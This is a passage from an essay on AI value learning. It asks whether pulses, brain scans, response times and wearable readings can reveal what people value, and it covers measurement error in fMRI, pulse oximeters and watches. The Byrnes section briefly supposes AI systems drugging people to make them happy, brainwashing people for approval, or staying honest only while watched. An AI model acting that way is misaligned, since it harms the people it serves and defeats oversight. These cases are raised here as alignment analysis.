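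Barrett and colleagues allow that faces can carry information, but argue that what a facial movement means depends on the situation. A system trained on the record would often have data on the situation, so it could distinguish a scowl over a tax form from a scowl in a quarrel. But most of the information would then come from the situation rather than the face. Bodily signals would mainly show that something mattered to the person at a particular moment, and perhaps how much, but not whether it was welcome.

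### Part of the process of choosing

Brain scans come closer to measuring valence. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. *The Valuation System* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 fMRI studies. The more people valued what was on offer, whether food or money, the more activity rose in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low behind the forehead) and the striatum (deeper in the brain). Some other regions responded to both very good and very bad outcomes, which looks more like arousal.

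These signals can carry information about choices people have not made yet. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* (2014), Smith, Bernheim and colleagues scanned people who were only looking at snacks, and used the scans to predict which snacks they would later choose. In principle, scans could help with decisions that people make once, such as whether to leave a sick father, because they could record responses to options the person never takes.

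However, the researchers first had to learn from people's choices which patterns of brain activity go with choosing something. If some of those choices were mistakes, estimates of value based on the scans will contain the same mistakes. Researchers who calibrated a scan on the smoker's purchases would predict that she buys cigarettes on Monday, and would interpret that as a high value for cigarettes.

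The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that "value" in the brain also has separate parts, which he calls "wanting" and "liking". His work involved dopamine, a chemical neurons use to signal to one another, which many people still call the pleasure chemical. Berridge and Robinson (1998) destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as ordinary rats do. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting, the pull towards a thing, and that liking, the pleasure of having it, depends on other chemicals and some very small brain regions.

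An animal can want something it has never liked. Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learnt to keep away from the lever. They then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although salt had never tasted good to them. Someone with a complete record of the rats' past rewards would have expected them to keep away.

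According to Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, drugs make the wanting system increasingly sensitive to anything that reminds a person of the drug, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. The smoker may therefore want her Monday cigarette intensely and barely enjoy it. An AI that measured value by dopamine would serve her cravings, and one that measured it by liking would serve her pleasure, but neither measure would capture her decision on Sunday night to quit. Berridge treats considered desires, like hers to quit, as another kind of wanting that relies on beliefs about what would be good.

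### What response times add

The time people take to choose may be the most useful signal for recovering their preferences, and measuring it requires no medical equipment. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can reveal preferences that can't be determined from choices alone.

Suppose the commuter walks on 80% of dry mornings. Softmax choice implies that she prefers walking on average, but only because it assumes a particular distribution for the random influences on her choices. Without that assumption, walking might be better for her by 1 unit on the mornings when she walks, and the bus better by 6 units on the rest, perhaps because her back hurts. Walking's average advantage would then be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 units, so she would prefer the bus on average even though she usually walks.

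Her hesitation gives this away. People generally choose faster when one option is much better, so she would dither on the mornings when walking wins narrowly and go straight to the bus stop when her back hurts. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a test. Walking is her preferred option on average if, for every time limit t,

P(she chooses walking within t) ≥ P(she chooses the bus within t)

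The proof is short. Let D be the momentary advantage of walking, which varies from morning to morning. Its average is

E[D] = ∫ [P(D > v) − P(D < −v)] dv, taken over all v from 0 upwards

If a larger advantage always means a faster choice, then deciding within t seconds means the advantage exceeded some amount v. The condition on times therefore makes the bracket at least zero for every v, so the average can't be negative. In the example of the woman with the bad back, the test fails at short time limits because all her fastest choices are for the bus.

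This removes an assumption that most methods for inferring preferences need, and it takes little extra work because websites already log how long people take to click. The theorem requires response times to reflect how strongly the person leans at that moment. A phone call in the middle of a purchase or a slow page breaks that link. More importantly, the method treats a person's preference as the average of her momentary leanings. The smoker picks up her usual packet in two seconds, so the test would indicate that she prefers smoking. Response times help correct for random noise, but not for systematic lapses like hers.

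### Goals of the body

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that alignment research pays too much attention to the brain. A thermostat has a goal in the thin sense that it keeps a room within a range of temperatures. By that standard the body has thousands of goals, such as keeping blood sugar steady and destroying early cancers. Miller calls these "body values". The brain doesn't represent most of them, so a system that learned only from what people say they want and what they choose would miss them.

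Miller has two good arguments. First, many people can't express preferences, because they are infants, under anaesthetic or in a coma, but their bodies still have specific needs. Second, acting on a stated preference sometimes endangers the body. An anorexic girl may insist that she shouldn't eat today while her heartbeat shows that she is close to starving to death. Miller thinks an assistant with access to her heart readings should take them into account, and hardly anybody would disagree.

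But the readings can matter without being a preference. They are evidence that she will die if she doesn't eat, and a system could act on that evidence because it cares about her. Most of Miller's examples are similar. A pregnant woman wants a healthy baby, so a good assistant needs to know about the placenta, but it can learn that from a textbook without assuming the placenta has values. One reader of Miller's argument similarly said that the body matters because the person's experience depends on it.

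Treating the body's goals as values in their own right also causes problems. Natural selection shaped them for reproduction, which most people would not call the purpose of their lives. Some harm the person directly, as when the immune system attacks the joints. Miller himself lists cases where the brain's goals should override the body's, including a dying patient who wants to stop treatment and a firefighter who goes back into a burning house. Somebody has to identify these cases, because the body's own workings don't distinguish them from the others.

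### Four hard cases

The readings can be compared by asking what a simple-minded system would do if it took each of them as its guide.

| Person | The signal is a feeling to improve | The signal is part of choosing | The signal is a goal of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| An addict in withdrawal | Relieve the distress, most quickly with the drug | Supply the drug, because the wanting is intense | Supply the drug, because the body has adapted to it |
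| A marathon runner in pain | Make him stop | Let him run, because something outweighs the pain | Make him stop before he injures himself |
| A mourner | Dull the grief | Nothing, because the person she longs for is dead | Find her company |
| A patient with a fever | Cool him down | Let him lie in bed | Leave the fever alone |

All three readings are evidence for giving the addict the drug, at least for the next hour. The evidence against it has to come from other sources, such as what she says on better days and what has happened to other people who kept taking it. Agreement between signals is weak evidence of what someone values, since the signals may all reflect the same craving.

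The runner's pain is real, and he would be glad to be rid of it. But he signed up knowing it would hurt, and finishing would probably mean less to him if it hadn't. A system could try to add up his feelings over a longer period, including his pride at the finish. That may give the right answer for most runners. But it would also imply that a man who collapses a mile short and never gets over it should have stayed at home, and he might disagree.

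Grief is the hardest case for any system that counts distress as bad. A widow hurts because she loved her husband, and she would probably refuse a pill that ended the pain by ending her attachment to him. Her signals of distress do reveal something she values, but they arise because she has lost it, and reducing them would do nothing for what she values.

During a fever, the brain raises the body's target temperature, so a patient at 38 degrees shivers and asks for a blanket. This seems to help fight some infections, which is a reason to leave the fever alone, but the patient's misery is a reason to lower it. Doctors can't learn from either the misery or the raised target whether lowering the fever affects recovery. Young and colleagues (2015) tested this on 700 intensive-care patients with fever and a suspected infection, giving some paracetamol and others a placebo. Over the next four weeks,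 the typical patient spent 23 days out of intensive care with the drug and 22 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Agents rewarded by pulses and brain waves

Researchers have already trained machines on signals of this kind, with some success on small tasks. In *Visceral Machines* (2019), McDuff and Kapoor had a few people drive a simulated car while a sensor on a finger recorded their pulse. When a driver is alarmed, blood vessels in the fingers tighten and each pulse wave gets smaller. McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the size of the wave from the view of the road, and gave a driving program the reward

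λ × (reward for the task) + (1 − λ) × (predicted calm)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The purpose of the second term is to warn the program early. A program with only a task reward learns that a wall is dangerous by hitting it, whereas a human driver's body reacts as the wall approaches. The program with both rewards learnt faster and crashed less during training. In a later study with Zadok, they used people's smiles in much the same way to reward exploration.

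Other researchers use the brain's response to mistakes. When someone sees a machine do the wrong thing, electrodes on the scalp pick up a characteristic wave within about half a second. Iturrate and colleagues (2015) asked twelve volunteers to watch a device move and judge whether each step brought it nearer to a target. A program decoded their brain waves, treated the error signals as punishment, and learnt to reach the target. The method worked with a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm.

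Recent successors are somewhat more ambitious. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used decoded error signals to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around an obstacle. The arm did about as well as one trained on a detailed, hand-written reward. Santaniello and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people who watched or guided programs in three tasks, including landing a spacecraft. They measured blood oxygen by shining near-infrared light through the forehead, and tried to infer from the readings how well the program was doing. Their classifiers scored 67% at telling two levels of performance apart and 46% with three, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. That is better than guessing, but far less accurate than feedback given by pressing a button would be.

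In all these experiments, everyone knew the goal. The volunteers wanted the arm to reach the target because the researchers had told them to. The error wave showed that the arm had moved the wrong way for that goal, and it would presumably look the same if the target were a bad one. Error signals therefore seem useful for detecting when a machine has misunderstood someone, but much less useful for finding out what that person should have asked for.

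### Training AI systems on brain data

Other proposals would use neuroscience more deeply. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest survey of them and evaluates each for both promise and feasibility.

One idea is to fine-tune AI systems on recordings of brain activity. Brain activity reflects how a person reaches an answer, so a system trained to match it might reach answers the same way instead of taking a shortcut. For example, a language model could learn to generate a sequence of simulated brain states before each reply and base the reply on them. Mineault and colleagues expect this to help most when people can't easily explain or demonstrate what they are doing, as in moral judgement, or when the hidden mental state itself is of interest, as with intent or malice.

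There is some evidence that fine-tuning models on brain scans works for perception. Mineault and colleagues describe a study by Moussa and colleagues, who fine-tuned three families of speech model on scans of people listening to stories. The models came to rely less on low-level features of sound and improved at tasks that depend on meaning. But when other researchers fine-tuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions, they found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suggest there may have been too little data. They recommend recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, ideally during games that involve cooperation and ethics.

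They also ask when brain data would be worth the expense. People convey about 39 bits per second in speech, and one estimate puts many other kinds of behaviour at no more than 10. Among the brain recordings they compare, electrodes inside the brain reach about 13 bits per second, fMRI about 7, and near-infrared light, the method Santaniello and colleagues used, less than 0.1. Asking people questions is usually cheaper and faster than recording their brains. The exceptions are electrodes that require surgery and some newer methods that researchers have barely tried on people.

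Even this comparison probably overstates how much brain data can reveal about values. Most of these rates measure how quickly a person can spell a word or pick out a target. Researchers can check those results because they know the right answer, but they have no comparable way to check what the smoker values. The case for brain data is strongest when behaviour can't supply the information at all, as with a patient who is conscious but unable to move.

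### Working out what the brain is rewarding

A second idea in the roadmap is to infer the objectives that the brain learns from and give AI systems the good ones. If researchers knew the reward function behind human motivation, they could keep the parts that make people cooperative and leave out aggression and the love of power.

One way to look for the brain's objectives is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see which network's internal activity best matches the brain's, but this has turned out to be a poor guide. Mineault and colleagues plot how well vision models match brain activity on nine datasets and find no improvement over six years, although the models improved greatly at other things. In one study of language, a network trained to predict the next word matched people's brain activity no better than a network trained to translate German into English. The people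 spoke only English, so their brains can't have been learning to translate German. Many objectives evidently lead to similar internal activity, much as many reward functions lead to the same choices.

Dopamine offers a more direct route. Many dopamine neurons fire more when things go better than expected and less when they go worse. Reinforcement learning uses the same quantity, called the reward prediction error:

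δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward the person expects from a situation, and γ is the discount factor. Mineault and colleagues suggest recording δ and working back to r, which might avoid inferring rewards from behaviour.

Potential shaping causes trouble here too, because it can change r without changing δ. It adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to r, but if the person's expectations also shift from V to V − Φ, the new terms cancel. The commuter's dopamine neurons would therefore fire in the same way whether she loves arriving at the canal bridge and hates leaving it, or doesn't care about the bridge at all. Researchers would have to measure her expectations separately and record her while she was being surprised, since a fully expected reward produces almost no error.

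Human rewards are also more complex than r. Mineault and colleagues point out that they have many components, change over a lifetime, and mostly fade as people get enough, just as water is less rewarding after a drink. They see this fading as good for safety, because an AI system whose rewards faded in the same way would stop making paperclips long before it had used up the planet's resources.

Songbirds offer an encouraging example. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and while it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when a note matches that song better than expected. So a brain can learn from another individual what to reward, then apply that standard on its own. Human ideals may work in a similar way, but researchers have traced the circuit only in birds, and nobody knows which signals would correspond to the tutor's song when a person learns to value honesty.

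### Mammalian values and social drives

Even if we can't recover the whole reward function, a rough outline of it might help. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) propose that human values consist of values shared by all mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. For the mammalian part, they use the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

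Sarma and Hay propose that an AI system start with these as its first guess about what people want, then refine the guess by watching them. With a better first guess, the system would need fewer examples and run fewer harmful experiments. They imagine a household robot that knows meat is nutritious and cooks the family cat. A robot that started out expecting people to form bonds of care would need far less evidence to learn that the cat is not food. They also hope that a shared foundation would make conflicts easier to resolve, because people who seem to want different things may have compatible underlying values.

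The outline also helps a little with the mourner. In young animals, the panic or grief system responds to separation and drives them back towards others. A system that had learned this would offer the mourner company before a sedative. It would still have to learn from her that other people's company doesn't replace her husband's.

Scientists don't agree on the list. Barrett has disputed Panksepp's view that each of these emotions has its own circuit. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, worry that many findings in psychology and biology don't replicate, and think the most urgent step is to repeat the important studies. They also offer a revised breakdown in which some human rewards, such as storytelling and giving gifts, build on the mammalian ones. A deeper problem is that the list describes what moves people, which isn't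 always what they endorse. Rage is one of the seven systems, for example, and a robot that expected people to feel rage would still need to be told whether to help them act on it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, starts from similar neuroscience but wants to use it to make AI systems care about what people value, because knowing what people value doesn't make a system care about it. He wants to give future systems that learn the way the brain does versions of the innate drives that make most people fairly kind. He thinks people's motives ultimately come from fairly simple, genetically specified circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that the rest of the brain learns to serve them.

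*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* concentrates on two social drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that someone admires you, and over time it develops into pride in being a certain kind of person. The paper proposes leaving out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

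Byrnes expects sympathy alone to go badly wrong. A powerful system that wanted only to see people happy might strap them to tables and give them heroin, an extreme case of the first column in the table above. He relies on approval to prevent this, because people who take pride in respecting others' wishes don't drug them against their will. The sympathy must also be strong enough to have an effect without overwhelming everything else, and he says that nobody knows the right strength.

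Byrnes acknowledges other difficulties. The system might extend its sympathy too narrowly and ignore people, or too widely and spend resources on caring for teddy bears. A system that mainly wanted admiration could get more by brainwashing people than by treating them well. And perhaps people are honest largely because they might get caught, in which case the same drive would not keep a machine honest if it was too clever to be caught. Byrnes thinks people can feel some pride even when nobody is watching. He suggests building on a strong dislike of confusion, which he believes leads some people to take pride in telling the truth, but he admits that this is a convoluted way to make an honest machine.

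To install the drives, engineers would first have to find the system's internal concepts of human emotions, so that the reward could depend on its estimate of what people are feeling. They might have it watch a great deal of video and then search its network for these concepts, though Byrnes notes that nobody has a complete model of human emotions to guide the search. The record would supply some of the training, but the system would also practise on live people, and the engineers would choose the drives, their strengths and whose approval counts. If the plan works, it would give the system a motive that a stored record of behaviour can't, but that motive would also reflect the engineers' own judgements about good character.

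### Looking inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result assumes an observer who knows everything a person would do, but not how her brain produces that behaviour. The result might therefore seem not to apply to an observer who also knew everything about her brain.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) uses Rebecca Gorman's idea of borrowing from system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of machines from measurements. He distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. Black-box access gives only its policy. White-box access also gives the internal machinery, including which parts feed into which. Structured white-box access adds labels showing which part holds beliefs, which holds preferences, and which selects actions.

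Observing the brain's decision circuits does constrain the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into actions. If we find circuits in a smoker's brain that compare options and respond to changes in what they offer, we can reject the explanation that she acts the same way whatever her reward function is. We could also learn that she forgot something or never considered an option, which we could only guess from her behaviour. Both kinds of evidence would let us predict much better how she would respond to help.

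Suppose, though, that a perfect scan of the smoker finds one circuit that responds to the sight of cigarettes, another that produces the pleasure of smoking, and a third that keeps her resolution to quit in mind and weakens when she is tired. On Monday mornings the first circuit overpowers the third, which explains exactly why she buys the packet. But the same neural activity fits two accounts of what she values. Her goal may be to quit, in which case the craving is a fault in her planning, or it may be to smoke, in which case the resolution is a fault that she overcomes on most Mondays.

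Without a label for what brain activity represents, a scan can't even show whether a person is seeking reward or harm. If she chooses the option with the most activity, that activity could stand for reward, meaning she picks the best option, or for harm, meaning she picks the worst.

White-box access narrows the problem but does not remove it. A few labels on the brain's machinery might replace a very long list of assumptions about which actions are mistakes, and many of those labels would be uncontroversial. People probably interpret each other in a similar way, by assuming that other minds are built like their own. The smoker could also help by saying which circuit she identifies with, although somebody would have to decide to believe her answer on Sunday night over her answer on Monday morning. Some preferences may also have no distinct part to label. A brain need not keep its goals in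 one place, and a wish such as being remembered kindly by her sister may be spread across much of what she knows and feels.

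## Measurement error in biological data

The argument's fifth premise is that instruments can measure bodily and brain signals well enough for a system to learn from them. Even if researchers knew which circuit in the smoker's brain kept her resolution to quit in mind, a system that used the circuit to help her would still have to measure the circuit's activity, and the measurement might be wrong.

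### Random and systematic error

Random error changes from one reading to the next and averages to zero over many readings. Systematic error shifts every reading in the same direction, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences and not from random error:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of random errors)

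If people's true cravings have a variance of 4 and random error has a variance of 6, the reliability of their scores is 4/10, or 0.4. Researchers usually estimate reliability by measuring the same people twice and checking how closely the scores agree. This assumes that the true scores haven't changed between measurements, as *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* (2025) points out. Cravings do change, so the method can count a real change as error.

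Random error makes relations look weaker than they are. Suppose the true strength of people's cravings has a correlation of 0.5 with how much they smoke. If a brain scan measures craving with a reliability of 0.4 and a diary measures smoking with a reliability of 0.8, the data will show a correlation of only

0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.28

When measurement error lowers a correlation from 0.5 to 0.28, the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 25% to 8%. Measuring a million people would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 0.28. Researchers who know how reliable both measures are can work back to 0.5, but they still won't know how strong any one person's craving is.

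Random error can also distort estimates of what matters to someone. Suppose a woman's satisfaction with her day depends equally on how calm she was and how well she slept, and the two vary independently and by the same amount. If her watch measures calm with a reliability of 0.4 and sleep with a reliability of 0.8, a standard regression will give calm half the weight of sleep. Just because the watch measures sleep better, a system that inferred her values this way would conclude that she cares twice as much about sleep as about calm.

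### What repeated readings can fix

If the errors in different readings are independent, the average of k readings, each with reliability ρ, has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging four readings, each with a reliability of 0.4, therefore gives a reliability of 1.6/2.2 ≈ 0.73, and the observed correlation between craving and smoking would rise from 0.28 to 0.38. It would take 14 readings to reach a reliability of 0.9.

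Averaging does not remove an error that repeats in all of a person's readings. Suppose 40% of the variation in single readings is real, 30% is random, and 30% comes from something that distorts each person's readings by the same amount every time, such as skin thickness. Averaging four readings raises the real share to 52%, and no number of readings can raise it above 57%. The test-retest correlation would be 0.7, which overstates the real share because a repeated error looks the same as a real difference between people.

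### Choosing the best-looking option

Noise does more damage when a system uses readings to choose. Suppose a system measures how much a person would value each of many options, with a reliability of 0.4, and picks the highest. An option can come top because it is good or because its error was large and positive, and usually both are true. If the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the best estimate of an option's true value is

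average + reliability × (reading − average)

An option that measures 3 units above average is therefore truly about 1.2 above, and the other 1.8 is luck.

The system overrates its choice more when it considers more options. The highest of 10 readings is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. At a reliability of 0.4, the system overrates its choice by about 0.9 standard deviations with 10 options and 1.9 with 1,000.

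If every option is equally noisy, the one with the highest reading is still the best choice, but the system may overestimate its value and accept drawbacks or risks that it doesn't justify. If some options are noisier than others, the system may also pick the wrong one. For example, an option that measures 2 above average with a reliability of 0.8 has an expected true value about 1.6 above average. That beats an option that measures 3 above average if the second option's reliability is below about 0.53. A system that knows the reliabilities can correct for this by shrinking each reading towards the average according to its reliability.

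The correction is too weak if errors are occasionally enormous. A watch with a loose strap might record a pulse of 30, and a planner that counted a low resting heart rate as reward would rate that morning as the commuter's best of the year and select actions to repeat it.

### Scanning people twice

A reliability of 0.4 is realistic for brain activity during a task. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, combined 90 earlier experiments that had scanned about 1,000 people in total more than once. The average reliability was 0.397 in the 77 experiments that reported every reliability calculated. The other 13 reported only figures above some threshold, which inflated their average to 0.705.

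Reliability remained low with better machines. Elliott and colleagues also analysed recent scans of 65 people who had repeated their tasks after an average of three to five months. Across 11 common tasks, the reliability of activity in the region each task was meant to engage ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. Measures of brain structure, such as the average thickness of the cortex, had reliabilities above 0.9. In the earlier experiments, reliability was also lower for regions beneath the cortex, which include the striatum, one of the two main regions that respond to how much people value an offer.

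On average across people, every task activated the expected region, so these figures don't mean that the scans are mostly noise. Psychologists had designed the tasks to affect everyone similarly, which leaves few real differences between people to measure. A system that serves the smoker mostly needs to compare her own responses to different options, and that comparison may be more reliable.

Brain scans can be a poor substitute for watching what people do. In a task that required people to hold back a response, *The YOUth cohort study* (2020) found a reliability of 0.85 for their behaviour but only about 0.5 for their brain activity. Behavioural measures aren't always so reliable, though. Elliott and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.45 for the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself.

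### Seventy analyses of the same scans

Researchers make many choices between scanning a brain and reporting a result, such as how to correct for head movement. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. The teams tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular regions, and no two teams used the same workflow.

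Across the nine hypotheses, the share of teams reporting support ranged from about 6% to 84%, according to the figures in *The Failure of Blobology* (2022). For five of them it was between 22% and 37%, so a reader who saw only one team's report could easily have been misled. Even teams with very similar brain maps partway through the analysis sometimes reached different conclusions. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the teams' results, they found substantial agreement about which regions were active. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from deciding whether a map supports a hypothesis.

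A system trained on unprocessed scans might avoid some of these processing decisions. If it trains on scans processed by one laboratory, the laboratory's choices become a systematic error because they affect every scan in the same way. Combining several workflows helps if each goes wrong differently, but a mistake they all share would remain. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025) develops methods for combining workflows but assumes that all of them are correct.

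Researchers still don't know exactly why the results vary so much. To help find out, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, ran 24 typical workflows on scans of 1,080 people and published the results. Some researchers have trained machines on scans made with near-infrared light (fNIRS), a cheaper method, but its results vary too, as *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025) reports.

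### Linking brains to behaviour

A system needs links between differences in people's brains and differences in their behaviour to learn what they are like from brain data. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, looked for such links in three datasets covering about 50,000 people. In their main analysis of 3,928 children, they calculated millions of correlations between brain measurements and 41 other measures, mostly of cognition and mental health. Ignoring sign, the median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated in new data was 0.16.

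Smaller studies had often reported correlations above 0.2. Marek and colleagues explain this by chance and selection. With 25 people, roughly the typical sample size, a correlation can easily be off by 0.5 in either direction, so two laboratories can reach opposite conclusions about the same link. Only large correlations are statistically significant in such a small sample, and journals prefer significant results. Stricter tests increase the inflation because only even larger correlations pass them. Published links are therefore overestimated for the same reason that the best-looking option is overrated.

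Unreliable scans only partly explain why the links between scans and behaviour are weak. Marek and colleagues give reliabilities of 0.48 for the relevant scans and 0.90 for the cognitive tests. At those reliabilities, perfect measurement would raise the correlation from 0.16 to only about 0.24, which accounts for 6% of the variation. Measurements of cortical thickness are already highly reliable, and their links to behaviour are also weak.

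Results are better when a program combines many brain measurements into one prediction. In Marek and colleagues' study, the best such prediction correlated at 0.39 with a measure of intelligence in people whose data had not been used for training. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argue that these predictions don't always need thousands of people. They object that Marek and colleagues estimated how much small studies exaggerate by scoring programs on the same data used to train them. Scored this way, a program can reach a correlation of about 0.5 even with scrambled data.

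Spisak and colleagues instead repeatedly held back some people's data for testing, which removed the exaggeration on average. Between 75 and 500 people were then enough for replicable predictions of five of the six characteristics they tried to predict. They warn against generalising too far, because their data came from young adults scanned on a single high-quality machine, and the characteristics were age and cognitive abilities.

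Intelligence is also probably easier to predict than values. Marek and colleagues found weaker links for mental health questionnaires than for cognitive tests, and *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) describes difficulty reproducing earlier results about personality. Researchers can improve their study designs as well as recruit more people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) show in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that better designs make results more replicable.

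### Blood oxygen and skin tone

Pulse oximeters make a kind of error that averaging can't remove. They shine light through a fingertip and estimate the blood's oxygen level from the amount of light it absorbs. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models that the English health service had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with blood samples taken at the same time.

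At the same true oxygen level, the devices read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. Even this small difference matters because doctors and patients act on thresholds. When the blood sample showed 92% or less, the devices read above 94% in 1% to 27% of cases for light skin and 8% to 62% for dark skin, depending on the model. These patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can increase the bias, so the difference may be smaller among people at home.

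Suppose two patients both have a true blood oxygen level of 91%, and a doctor acts on any reading of 92% or below. The device is right on average for the first patient but reads 1.5 points too high for the second, who has darker skin. Its random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. With a single reading, the doctor misses the first patient 31% of the time and the second 60%. If she averages four readings, she misses the first 16% of the time and the second 69%. A health assistant that learnt from such readings would underestimate how ill its darker-skinned users were, and more data of the same kind would narrow its estimates without correcting the bias.

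Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this because the international standard for oximeters combines systematic and random error in a single figure. Martin and colleagues found that random error dominates the figure, so it hardly reflects the effect of skin tone. The standard requires data from only ten people and doesn't specify their skin tones. In January 2025 the US regulator published draft guidance that recommends testing at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, but it would still allow a difference of 1.5 points.

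An oximeter that uses lasers may work better. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025) found in experiments on pigs that pigment makes the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen. Ordinary oximeters use light-emitting diodes, which produce a mixture of wavelengths. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025) describes a small trial in which a laser prototype almost eliminated the difference between darker and lighter skin. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, also argue from a mathematical model that light of a single wavelength could minimise the problem.

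### Watches and rings

Consumer devices measure some things well. *Keeping Pace with Wearables* (2024), which summarises reviews covering 391 studies, puts the typical error in heart rate at about 3%, though the error varies with the device, the activity and the wearer's skin tone. Measurements of heart rate variability, the small changes in time between beats, are accurate at rest but less accurate when people move. An assistant that used this signal to detect stress would therefore be more accurate while the commuter sat at her desk than while she walked to work.

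Estimates of calories burned are much worse. *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers* (2026) explains that watches calculate energy use from movement, heart rate and facts about the wearer instead of measuring it. In one running study it reviews, errors ranged from −25% to +38%.

Much of this error is systematic. According to *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (2025), Garmin devices underestimated energy use 69% of the time, while Polar devices overestimated it 69% of the time. Someone who switched from Garmin to Polar could seem to have become more active without changing what they did. The guide also reports that wearables generally tend to underestimate energy use but overestimate it during intense exercise. An AI planner that searched for activities with the highest recorded calorie count would therefore favour intense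 exercise more than the true figures justify.

### Checking the science of values

Errors in published research can mislead an AI system as much as instrument errors can. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) argue that value learning needs reproducible neuropsychology. If a system's first guess about human values comes from neuroscience, as Sarma and Hay proposed, a false finding would bias its later inferences, at least until it had enough evidence to correct the mistake.

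Nobody can repeat every study, so Sarma and colleagues propose concentrating on "linchpin" results, which would greatly increase confidence in a whole body of research if they were replicated. Researchers would nominate studies on an open website and debate which to repeat first. Sarma and colleagues suggest starting with emotions, where Panksepp and Barrett disagree about how much is innate.

The later evidence on brain scans strengthens Sarma and colleagues' case for replication. That case also applies to systems that nobody has deliberately given a theory of values, because a language model trained on scientific papers learns from the inflated results as well as the corrections. But replication mainly guards against chance and selective reporting, not against a bias in the instrument, so two laboratories that use the same oximeter will reproduce each other's bias. Sarma and colleagues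 accept that replication suits only some of the relevant findings, and that experts will have to settle other disputes by discussion.

### What more data can recover

Optimists can reply that a general AI system would have far more data than any of these studies, and could learn to combine weak signals. This is largely right for random error. A watch takes thousands of readings a night, so random errors mostly cancel in the average resting heart rate. Spisak and colleagues cite a program that learnt to detect physical pain from the brain scans of only about 20 people. It has a reliability of 0.84 and has worked on more than 600 people in 20 other studies. It tracks changes within a person, which is closer to what a system serving the smoker would need than a comparison between people.

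Averaging brain scans across people can also reveal things that their choices don't. *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (2025) describes experiments in which about 40 people in a scanner looked at crowdfunding appeals or videos. Activity in part of their striatum helped to forecast which ones much larger groups would choose online, while the scanned people's own choices did not significantly help. This is good evidence that noisy scans contain usable information about what people in general will choose, but such a forecast doesn't show what any individual wants.

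More data can correct a systematic error only if the error can be detected from the data. A system given oximeter readings, skin tones and blood samples from thousands of patients could learn how much to subtract from each patient's reading. Given only the readings, it would learn to reproduce the bias. Combining data from a watch, a scan and a diary helps if their errors are unrelated, but not if all three are wrong in the same direction.

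Researchers discovered the oximeters' bias by comparing the readings with blood samples. They have no similar check on what the smoker values, so ten thousand more scans of her could all share an error that nobody would notice.

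## Recorded outcomes and the choice of the wrong measure

The argument's sixth premise is that recorded outcomes show which decisions were good. A hospital records whether a patient survives her operation, whatever a brain scan suggests about her, so outcomes might provide the independent check that scans lack. If the premise is true, a system can use outcomes as its reward without inferring anyone's preferences.

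### Outcomes of decisions that nobody took

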